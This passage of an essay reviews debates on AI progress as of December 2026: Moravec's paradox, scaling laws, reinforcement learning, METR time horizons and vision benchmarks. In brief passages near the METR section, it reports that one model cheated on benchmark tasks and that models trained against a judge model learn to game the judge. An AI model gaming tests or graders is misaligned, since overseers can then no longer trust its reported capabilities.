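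The largest study of this kind also shows how selection bias can go unnoticed. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge LLM answers to more than 6,000 tasks from real jobs. Making a task ten times longer lowered the share of acceptable answers by only about seven percentage points, from a base of 60%. But the researchers had used GPT-4 to select tasks where an LLM should save at least a tenth of the time, and they left out purely physical work. The study therefore excluded many of the tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines.

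These studies support the claim that a task being easy for people is an unreliable sign that it will be easy for machines, especially when it involves space or movement. They refute the stronger claim that whatever is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa.

### Is reasoning really easy?

Narayanan also disputes the other half of the paradox, that reasoning is easy for machines. Moravec had praised programs such as STRIPS, which planned how to stack blocks in the 1970s. Narayanan replies that such programs worked only in closed domains and failed on real problems, where reasoning requires common sense. Common sense is supposed to be hard for machines, so reasoning in an open domain must be hard too. He suspects there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without the foundations animals took hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

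He wrote early in 2026 that AI reasoning good enough to replace experts in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research was "still very much unsolved". That claim is untenable for much of mathematics. By September, AI systems had made breakthroughs on long-standing open problems, which Wang and colleagues took as a sign that the latest systems are comparable to highly skilled human researchers. The breakthroughs also count against the suspicion about animal foundations, since an LLM has no animal past. One could reply that it borrows the results from people's writing.

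Success in mathematics does not show that machines will succeed in law or business. Nobody knows in advance which mathematical ideas will work, but a finished proof is either valid or not. Narayanan suggested that the real limit on machine reasoning might be a lack of verifiers, meaning ways to check answers. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once who won each one, whereas nobody can grade millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately. If he is right, machines should become good at mathematics sooner than at law. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, legal work did have the lowest success rate of any job family, but models from 2025 or earlier still succeeded 50% of the time.

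### Skills that leave no record

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a friend's face in a crowd or ride a bicycle, but they can't state the rules they follow. In 2014 the economist David Autor argued that this tacit knowledge explained why computers had replaced bookkeepers sooner than cleaners. Programmers can write down the steps of bookkeeping but not how to clean around a stranger's belongings.

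Learning from examples removed that obstacle, as the vision network of 2012 had already shown. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of Go, a game whose experts often cannot explain their best moves. The difficulty then shifts from stating the rules to recording people using the skill. Faces can be photographed and the moves of a Go match can be written down, but there is usually no record of what a plumber feels when a joint is about to fail.

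In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) apply the same idea to thinking. The internet contains plenty of people's conclusions but much less about how they noticed a mistake, dropped a bad plan or had a sudden insight. Mineault and colleagues expect models to be weak at these things and propose training them on new kinds of data, including eye movements, recordings of people thinking aloud, and brain activity. They tested three leading models by asking them to write a program for practising chess endgames. The models wrote competent code for a board with movable pieces but often filled the program with illegal positions, and they never checked the positions with the chess software they had already loaded.

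One small test is not enough to support the theory, and Mineault and colleagues accept that newer models may already pass it. The theory also risks becoming circular, because whenever a model fails at something, one can say afterwards that there was too little data. A fair test would measure how much data exists for a range of skills before looking at how models perform on them.

### Skills that are cheap to check

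A model does not need human examples if it can practise and find out whether it succeeded. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, based a forecast on this idea in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, 2025). Some tasks are much easier to check than to do, such as a sudoku that may take an hour to solve but that anyone can check in moments. Other tasks are quick to do but slow to check. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a second, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years.

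Wei's "law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easy the task is to check. A task suits training if everyone agrees on what a good answer is, checking takes seconds, many answers can be checked at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and it can rank answers instead of only passing or failing them. He predicted that within a few years AI would solve every solvable problem with all five properties.

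This list leaves out the time each attempt takes, which matters for tasks like folding laundry. A camera could judge a folded shirt fairly well, but a robot that needs two minutes per shirt can make only 720 attempts a day, provided that something crumples the shirt again each time. A million attempts would take it almost four years, while a computer can check a million sudoku grids in seconds. Wei mentions that slow repetition has held back progress in the physical world, but it deserves as much weight as the difficulty of checking.

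The cost of checking may also limit the use of AI after training. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that a company can hand over a task only if a machine can do it cheaply and a person can afford to check the result. The cost of checking includes the time a mistake could go unnoticed. A flaw in a pension plan, for example, may not be discovered for thirty years.

### The explanations on five cases

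| Task | What happened | Evolution | Choice of examples | Data and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Machines beat the champion in 1997 | Early, as a new skill | A favourite example | Early, since the rules decide who won |
| Image recognition | Rapid progress from 2012 | Late, as an old skill | Dropped once machines improved | Soon after labelled photographs became plentiful |
| Fluent language | Chatbots from 2022 | Between chess and movement | Dropped once machines improved | Soon after enough text was online |
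| Proof | Easy theorems in 1956, long-standing open problems in 2026 | Early, as a new skill | Early successes retold, later failures forgotten | Once models could learn from checked attempts |
| Folding laundry | Still unreliable in 2026 | Last | A favourite example | Late, with few records and slow practice |

The evolutionary account explains chess and laundry well, but it clearly fails on image recognition, an old and vital skill that machines acquired years before they could hold a conversation. Erdil can answer that data matters too, but then the explanation rests on data rather than evolution. His two signs of an optimised skill can also conflict. Language is new in evolutionary terms, which suggests early automation, but nearly everyone speaks fluently, and such low variation suggests late automation. Others also had trouble judging how hard language would be for machines. In 2021,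 the year before ChatGPT came out, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell listed "carrying on a conversation" among the hardest challenges for machines in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), along with making sense of a scene and walking along a crowded pavement.

The choice of examples explains why people tell these stories and not others, and why few now cite vision as proof of Moravec's paradox, but not why laundry took longer than chess. Narayanan therefore makes no forecast about robots. He warns that a breakthrough could come tomorrow, as it did in vision, and that believing in the paradox gives false comfort to anyone worried about physical jobs.

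An explanation based on data and feedback fits all five cases, but partly because one can choose afterwards which of the two to stress. Ease of checking alone is a poor guide to when machines will master a task. The rules of Go are as clear as those of chess, yet a machine first beat a top Go player 19 years after one had beaten a top chess player. Software for checking proofs existed for about half a century before models could learn research mathematics with its help. Easy checking lets a model practise, but developers also need a learning method that can use the feedback and enough computing power to run it.

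Cases where the explanations predict different results can still distinguish between them. Walking is at least as old as anything people do with their hands, so the evolutionary explanation gives no reason to expect machines to learn it sooner. But a robot can practise walking in a simulator, where software detects every fall and a new attempt takes almost no effort, while the behaviour of cloth is much harder to simulate. Humanoid robots can already sprint but cannot finish a basket of washing, which supports the explanation based on feedback.

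Senior management is a better test because the outcome is not yet known. Erdil expected machines to take over much of it early because executives differ so widely in ability, though he admitted that training data would be especially scarce. Wei's reasoning suggests the opposite, because a company's strategy may take years to succeed or fail and nobody can rerun those years with a different one. The two views also conflict over novels, since writers vary widely and data is plentiful, but there is no agreed way to check quality. Variation between people will look like the better guide if LLMs learn to run companies and write excellent novels before robots can clean a kitchen, and ease of checking will look like the better guide if LLMs keep proving theorems while their strategies and stories remain mediocre.

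## What scaling improves and what could stop it

The vision network of 2012 did what decades of hand-written rules had not, mainly because it had more examples and computing power. Researchers have since measured how much language models improve with more of each. The gains are very regular, but they are gains in predicting text, which is only indirectly related to the skills in dispute.

### The scaling law

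In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that their errors fell along smooth curves as the models, the data and the computation grew. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The loss is the pretraining error, −log p, averaged over every token in a test text. The logarithm is natural, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

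N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A and B set the size of the errors caused by a limited model and limited data, while a and b set how quickly those errors shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. Hoffmann's team estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

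The first row of the table applies the formula to Chinchilla, the largest model the team trained. The next two rows each multiply its size and data by ten.

| Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | A/N^a | B/D^b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |
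| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 1.69 |

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so each step down the table takes a hundred times as much computation. Each step also halves the avoidable part of the loss, from about 0.25 to 0.12 and then to 0.06. Researchers also express loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Chinchilla's perplexity of 6.9 means that its predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 6.9 equally likely tokens. The first hundredfold increase in computation lowers perplexity to 6.1, and the lowest possible value is 5.4.

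These returns diminish from the start, so diminishing returns alone don't show that scaling has stopped working. The formula is only a fit to experimental results, and its constants depend on the text, how it is split into tokens, and the training method. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted the same data in 2024 and estimated E at about 1.82.

### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

Moravec argued in 1976 that AI mostly lacked computing power. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made a more careful version of the argument in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but search and learning, general methods that could use more computation, eventually did better. Sutton called the lesson bitter because it made so much clever work unnecessary.

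The scaling hypothesis goes further, holding that a large enough network trained on enough varied data will acquire most mental skills without anyone designing them in. The essayist Gwern set it out in 2020, after GPT-3 had learned to translate and do simple arithmetic from text prediction alone. Sutton's examples show that general methods beat hand-built ones, but they do not establish that any particular general method is good enough. In 2025, Sutton said he regarded LLMs as a dead end because they imitate people instead of learning from their own experience.

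### Why loss does not forecast skills

A model's abilities can change suddenly while its loss falls smoothly, because loss is an average over every token and most tokens don't depend on any given skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on spotting the decisive step in a proof, and a better model raises the probability of those tokens from 1% to 90%. The model would be far better at mathematics, but its average loss would be only 0.00045 lower, a tiny fraction of the fall between the first two rows of the table.

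If a job takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the job correctly in about one attempt in 200. At 99% per step, it succeeds in about three attempts in five. Someone who recorded only finished jobs would see a sudden jump in skill, even though accuracy on each step had improved gradually.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that most AI methods harness the intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor, and proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures for loss, which are about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. The typical probability of the correct token therefore rose from about 40% to 47%. Nobody could have predicted the mathematics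 from that change. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, made the same point: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

### Running out of text

If developers ran out of data and D stayed at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula implies that even an infinitely large model could not get below a loss of 1.85, which is worse than the loss in the second row of the table. Ilya Sutskever told a conference in December 2024 that pretraining as researchers knew it would end, because there is only one internet.

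That limit is some way off. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, and that developers would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. With 300 trillion tokens, the data term in the formula falls to 0.036, so prediction error would already be close to its floor. However, this extrapolates far beyond the models that Hoffmann's team trained.

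Developers can also get more out of the text they have. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to about four times works almost as well as using new text, after which the benefit fades. Choosing better text helps more. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined publicly available training methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They found that better data had cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, millions of times fewer than a leading model, and their tests were fairly easy, so the ratio may differ for leading models.

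### Money, power and chips

If each halving of the avoidable loss takes a hundred times as much computation, scaling depends on how fast computing power grows. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If training runs grew at the same rates, a hundredfold increase would take about five years at 2.5-fold and two and a half at sixfold.

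Electricity supply and chip manufacturing capacity also limit scaling. Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that developers could probably carry out a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030, about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's, and that electricity would be the tightest constraint. Investors would also have to be willing to pay for it.

But the best models of 2026 needed far smaller runs. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December that most Claude models released that year each took fewer than 10^26 operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of figures Anthropic had just published. That is less than twice the computation in the second row of the table. Better algorithms and data have let developers do much more with the same number of operations. A shortage of chips would still hurt, because companies also need them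 for experiments, producing training data and reinforcement learning.

### The floor under the loss

E, the floor on a model's loss, mostly measures how unpredictable the text is, not how intelligent a model can become. A novelist may call a character Anna or Maria, and no amount of intelligence will tell a reader which. A model that reached this floor would have found every pattern in the text, including those that most people miss. For instance, to predict the last line of a difficult calculation, it would have to do the calculation or find a shortcut, even though the author may have needed a computer.

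The loss also doesn't measure skills that leave no written record, so if LLMs plateau below human level in plumbing, for example, E is unlikely to be the reason.

### Theorems about transformers

Nearly all LLMs are transformers, networks that process the tokens in their context in parallel through a fixed number of layers. In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed mathematically that a transformer making a single pass cannot solve some problems that require many dependent steps, if the inputs can be arbitrarily long.

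Following five cups through a series of shuffles is a problem of this kind. A network can combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. That takes 10 rounds for 1,000 shuffles and 20 for a million, so a long enough sequence needs more rounds than any fixed number of layers can provide. The theorem assumes that the precision of the network's numbers grows only slowly with the length of the input, and it relies on a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory that circuits of fixed depth cannot solve certain problems. The theorem also has little bearing on short sequences, since a hundred layers leave room for many rounds.

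A model can avoid this limit by writing out its reasoning step by step. If it writes down the position of the cups after each shuffle, it only has to make one small update at a time, and it can read its earlier notes. In 2024 Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer allowed enough written steps can, in principle, solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps. Carlini suggested that LLMs might never reason more than a fixed number of steps ahead, but that limit applies only when a model works in a single pass without writing out its steps.

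Writing steps down lets errors accumulate. A model that gets each shuffle right 99.9% of the time will follow 1,000 of them correctly in only 37% of attempts. It would do better to write a five-line program and run it, which it can do if its harness has a code tool. Even if a proof shows that a suitable network exists, training may not find it.

Another theorem, by Ziwei Xu and colleagues (2024), implies that every LLM must give false answers to some questions. The proof lists all possible models and constructs a set of correct answers that differs from each model's answers on at least one question. The same argument applies to any computer program, so it gives no reason to expect a different design to do better, and it doesn't show whether the errors will be common or important. None of these theorems identifies a human skill that an LLM with written reasoning and tools must lack.

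### The wall of 2024

Fears of a plateau peaked in November 2024. The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, had improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic, and Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on social media that "there is no wall".

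Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, felt vindicated, having argued in his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that scaling laws were only generalisations from past experience and that predicting words was not the same as understanding. He thought neural networks generalise badly beyond their training data, so they would keep making things up and failing at unfamiliar problems until developers combined them with symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit rules and facts. He also correctly predicted that 2024 would bring many models of about GPT-4's quality and no great leap in pretraining.

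OpenAI's figures, published two years later, support the reports about pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that loss differed little between GPT-4, from early 2023, and GPT-5.2, from late 2025. The stall ended in early 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen by about 0.022 a year until then and by about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast.

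The most ordinary explanation is in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum post which argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the stall was largely an engineering problem at one company. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the sharp bend might come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but points out that OpenAI used a small test set taken from its own code, and that its older models divided text into tokens differently. The exact factor of seven is therefore uncertain, though a measurement problem would not explain the mathematics.

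### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Models improved greatly during the stall because developers had found another way to train them. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, two months before the worst of the headlines. On a difficult American math contest for school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%.

DeepSeek's r1, which Carlini used as his example, shows how this training works:

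1. The program gives the model a problem with a known answer and has it write, say, 16 separate solutions, each with its reasoning.
2. Software checks the final answers and awards 1 point for a correct one and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose four are right, for an average of 0.25.
3. The program subtracts the average from each score, so correct solutions get +0.75 and wrong ones −0.25.
4. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the correct solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, then moves to another problem.

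Over many rounds, an early version of r1 raised its score on the same contest from 15.6% to 71%. Its solutions also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it how.

If all 16 solutions are wrong, or all are right, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Training therefore needs problems that the model can solve sometimes but not always, which is one reason a strong pretrained model helps so much. Training also rewards each solution as a whole, so a lucky guess or a pointless detour counts as good reasoning if the answer is correct.

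Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or makes existing ones more dependable. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported in 2025 that models given hundreds of attempts at each problem often solved more problems before reinforcement learning than after it. This suggests that the training mostly taught models to find, in fewer attempts, solutions they could already reach. The distinction matters less when training goes on for much longer, and it is hard to believe that any earlier model would have found the proofs of 2026 in a few hundred attempts.

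The first gains could not continue at the same speed indefinitely. Reasoning training initially used a small fraction of the computation used for pretraining, so companies could increase it tenfold and then tenfold again within months. Josh You of Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that once reasoning training took up a large part of the budget, it could grow only as fast as the budget.

A more lasting limit is that many kinds of work, such as choosing a new research direction, have no automatic check to supply the reward. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at such work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the proposed tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can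 use another model as the judge, but then the trained model learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly.

Marcus had expected progress to need symbolic tools, and in 2025 he argued that the success of models that write and run code proved him right. He is partly right, because programs are symbolic and tools make models far more reliable. But the model still determines what to compute, an ability it learned through training, and the sufficiency claim already includes tools among the known methods. The discoveries in mathematics are harder to reconcile with Marcus's view, because a proof that nobody had found was not in the training data.

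### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how its researchers estimate it. They pay professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and average the times of those who succeed. Then they run each model six times on every task and fit a curve such as

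P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and k is 1, the model should succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours, since models usually finish much faster than people.

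METR first estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months, and Newsroom America gives a more recent figure of four months. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that any result above 16 hours was unreliable because its tasks were too short. In November, its next update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. It found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that judgment lagged behind coding.

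Horizons differ widely between kinds of work. When METR compared several fields in July 2025, the best models had horizons of an hour or more in mathematics, science questions and programming, but only about two minutes in visual computer use, where an agent clicks and types in ordinary software. METR found similar exponential growth in most of these fields, which suggests that the weaker ones are behind rather than at a plateau. Closing a thirtyfold gap would take about five doublings, or 20 months at the recent pace in software. However, the pop-up windows that defeated agents in *OSWorld 2.0* show that a model's weaknesses do not always depend on how long a task takes a person.

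The individual horizons are also much less certain than the trend. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. METR (2026) later corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a plausible error in the human times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

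A tenfold increase in a model's time horizon is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as difficult for models as those taking 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A doubling time estimated partly from progress on the shorter tasks may not accurately predict growth at longer horizons.

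Cheating can make a benchmark result almost meaningless. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of about 11 hours if METR counted its cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. Even without cheating, success on METR's tasks covers only part of what an employer wants, because the tasks are self-contained and software can score them. Models do worse on messier tasks, and their results fall substantially when people judge the whole piece of work.

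### Capability indices and the figures of December 2026

Models can quickly approach the highest score a single test allows, which looks like a plateau on a chart. Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% three years later. GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, and then companies stopped reporting the score. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly.

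Epoch AI tries to avoid the problem by combining many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the tests that models share to compare old models with new ones. It found that the best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. In a related analysis, it found an acceleration in three of four measures of capability. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the faster trend began when people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall.

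The blogger nostalgebraist breaks this down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page of notes begun in 2024). OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company may have sped up only once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, the index is not evidence that progress will keep accelerating, though steady progress at the faster rate would still be far from a plateau.

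Anthropic published its own losses on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 work on scaling laws. The table gives some of the figures that 机器之心 reports, with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The two companies measured loss on different data, so losses are comparable only within a company.

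| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but very different scores, because loss measures only pretraining and o1 was trained to reason afterwards. GPT-4.5, the model once called Orion, predicted text better than o3 but scored lower. Pretraining and reasoning training both improved models in 2026. The loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 to 0.279 in the two years to February 2025, and from 0.250 to 0.225 in the seven months from April to November 2026.

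It is still unclear why OpenAI's loss began to fall so much faster in 2026 while the Epoch index showed no comparable change. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), researchers at METR have suggested, only as a hypothesis, that some models gain more than others from producing more tokens when they reason.

### What a plateau would look like

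Pretraining would have plateaued if several large increases in computation and good data barely lowered the loss, or lowered it without making the finished models more capable. OpenAI's flat stretch before 2026 did not meet this test, because the company managed only one large increase, GPT-4.5, and it lowered the loss. The capability index would show a plateau if scores did not rise over several generations of models, even though the tests still had room for improvement. Time horizons would show one if they stopped growing even though METR had enough longer tasks to detect growth.

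Companies could also halt scaling deliberately. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in November that the company would delay pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks to work on safety. Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits to how far they reduce loss, which could flatten the curves for years.

None of these series shows a plateau as of December 2026. But they mostly cover text, programming and mathematics, and an average can keep rising while one of its parts does not improve. METR's tests of judgment found a weakness, but a single round of tests cannot show whether models are stuck or improving slowly. A model's time horizon in software could also double every four months without the model ever getting better at physical judgments, such as whether a cup is about to tip over.

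## Perception and understanding of the physical world

Judging whether a cup is about to tip over takes good eyesight and some knowledge of how objects behave. LLMs now describe most photographs well, but in published tests they still make mistakes about simple pictures that few six-year-olds would make. Some researchers expect better components and more training to fix these mistakes. Yann LeCun disagrees. He wrote in 2022 that language alone would never be enough, and he thinks models trained to predict words or pixels will never properly understand the physical world.

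### How a picture reaches the model

A typical system divides a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into 4,096 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a patch is a list of 768 numbers. A separate network, the vision encoder, turns each list into a vector that also reflects the surrounding patches, so the vector for a plain brown square might represent part of a dog's ear. Many systems then merge each block of four neighbouring vectors into one, which leaves 1,024 and saves computation. Finally, a small network converts these vectors to the size the LLM uses for words.

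Detail can disappear at every stage. If the software shrinks a large picture before the encoder receives it, small print may become unreadable. A thin line that crosses forty patches arrives as forty fragments, and the network has to work out which ones join up. The encoder's training also affects which details it records. CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI released in 2021 and that many later models used, learned by matching pictures to their captions. A caption might mention a dog on a lawn but rarely says which way the dog is facing, so this training did little to make CLIP record it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), a review that compares people with AI models, describes tests in which models built on CLIP gave wrong answers about pairs of pictures that any person could tell apart but CLIP could not.

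Even when the encoder keeps a detail, the LLM may ignore it and answer from what it learned from text. One group that Xie and Alanwar cite blurred the pictures in twelve sets of test questions, sometimes until nothing was visible, and many of the answers did not change. Speech models have a similar weakness. Another group synthesised clips in which the words contradicted the voice, such as a young adult saying "I am an elderly adult". When asked about the voice, twelve models answered correctly in only 6% to 31% of cases, and gave the answer the words suggested in 64%.

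Xie and Alanwar also tested six open models themselves. They recoloured objects in photographs, for instance making a banana purple, and asked what colour the object was. The models named the colour in the picture 64% to 79% of the time. Writing "banana" instead of "object" in the question lowered that rate by four to nine percentage points. Expectations from text did interfere, but the models still usually answered according to the picture.

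In another experiment, each model had to estimate where a mark lay on a ruler, using a blurred picture and a sentence that gave a range. The two disagreed slightly. If errors follow a bell curve, the best estimate is a weighted average in which the picture's weight is

w = (1/s²) / (1/s² + 1/t²)

where s is the typical error of the picture and t that of the sentence. With errors of 1 and 2 centimetres, the picture should get a weight of 0.8. People combine sight and touch in roughly this way. Xie and Alanwar used a version of the rule suited to ranges and found that all six models gave the picture more weight when it was the more reliable source, but not by enough. When the ideal weight rose by 10 points, theirs rose by between 1 and 8. Depending on the model, 39% to 78% of the answers were simply the midpoint of the range in the sentence.

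Xie and Alanwar attribute the neglect of pictures to training. A network learns to use whichever source best predicts the right answer, so if the wording of most questions is enough to predict it, the network learns to neglect the picture. Reinforcement learning can make this worse. In one study they cite, video models stopped using the video unless the developers added a penalty early enough. This suggests that the neglect is a flaw developers can train away rather than a limit of the method. The six models were also small by commercial standards, with at most 32 billion parameters.

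### Tests of basic sight

*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on ten kinds of puzzle that children can do by the age of six or seven, such as reading a clock, choosing the missing piece of a jigsaw and following one line through a tangle. There were 50 questions of each kind. Three children aged six or seven took the same test. The table shows scores out of 100.

| Ability | Children | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
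|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering visual details | 96.4 | 52.7 | 82.0 |
| Telling similar things apart | 95.5 | 41.6 | 78.0 |
| Recognising incomplete shapes | 95.3 | 47.3 | 70.7 |
| Judging positions and angles | 93.8 | 35.3 | 67.3 |
| Ignoring distractions | 95.1 | 34.7 | 58.0 |
| Following lines and sequences | 95.8 | 28.7 | 48.0 |
| Average | 95.3 | 40.1 | 67.3 |

GPT-5 was the best of the 20 models. It did worst at following lines, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this is because patches break a continuous line into pieces, though they did not test this by changing the patches. They also conclude that scaling will not be enough, because larger open models hardly did better than smaller ones. In the Qwen3-VL family, the versions with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters scored 34, 39 and 36. This is weak evidence, since the largest uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one token.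 OpenAI's models improved much more. GPT-4o trailed the children by 55 points, and GPT-5, released fifteen months later, trailed them by 28.

Later models have done fairly well on other tests, though the scores are not comparable. *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested 45 models on picture questions meant for children at the end of primary school. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 78%, where guessing would score 25%.

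For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked students on an AI course in October 2025 for questions that people find easy but leading chatbots had failed. They then tried the questions on newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 67% of the picture questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 59%, while both scored above 80% on text-only questions. No model scored more than 60% on questions that required counting objects in a picture. These scores exaggerate how often models go wrong in ordinary use, because the students deliberately chose failures. There were also only about 43 picture questions, too few to rank the top two models with confidence. Santelmo and colleagues did find substantial gains between generations, for instance from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3.

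All these tests predate the leading models of December 2026, so they probably understate what LLMs can now do. On this evidence, the gap between LLMs and children has narrowed quickly but not closed. It remains wide when a model must follow a line, count objects or, as Tan and colleagues found, mentally rotate a shape. Tools might help, since a model that can run code could use it to enlarge part of a picture or count objects. However, Santelmo and colleagues found that tools sometimes lowered accuracy.

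### LeCun's data argument

LeCun spent twelve years as Meta's chief AI scientist before leaving to build world models at a new company, AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he raised $1 billion for it. In an interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he said he had no doubt that machines would eventually match human intelligence in every domain, though he disputes the method for getting there.

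His simplest argument compares how much data a child and an LLM receive. In a talk that 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* published in Chinese in September 2026, he put all the public text on the internet at about 30 trillion tokens of two or three bytes each. At three bytes, that comes to

30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 90 terabytes

which would take one person about 400,000 years to read. A child's eyes send signals to the brain along some two million nerve fibres, each carrying about one byte a second. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 11 hours a day, and has received

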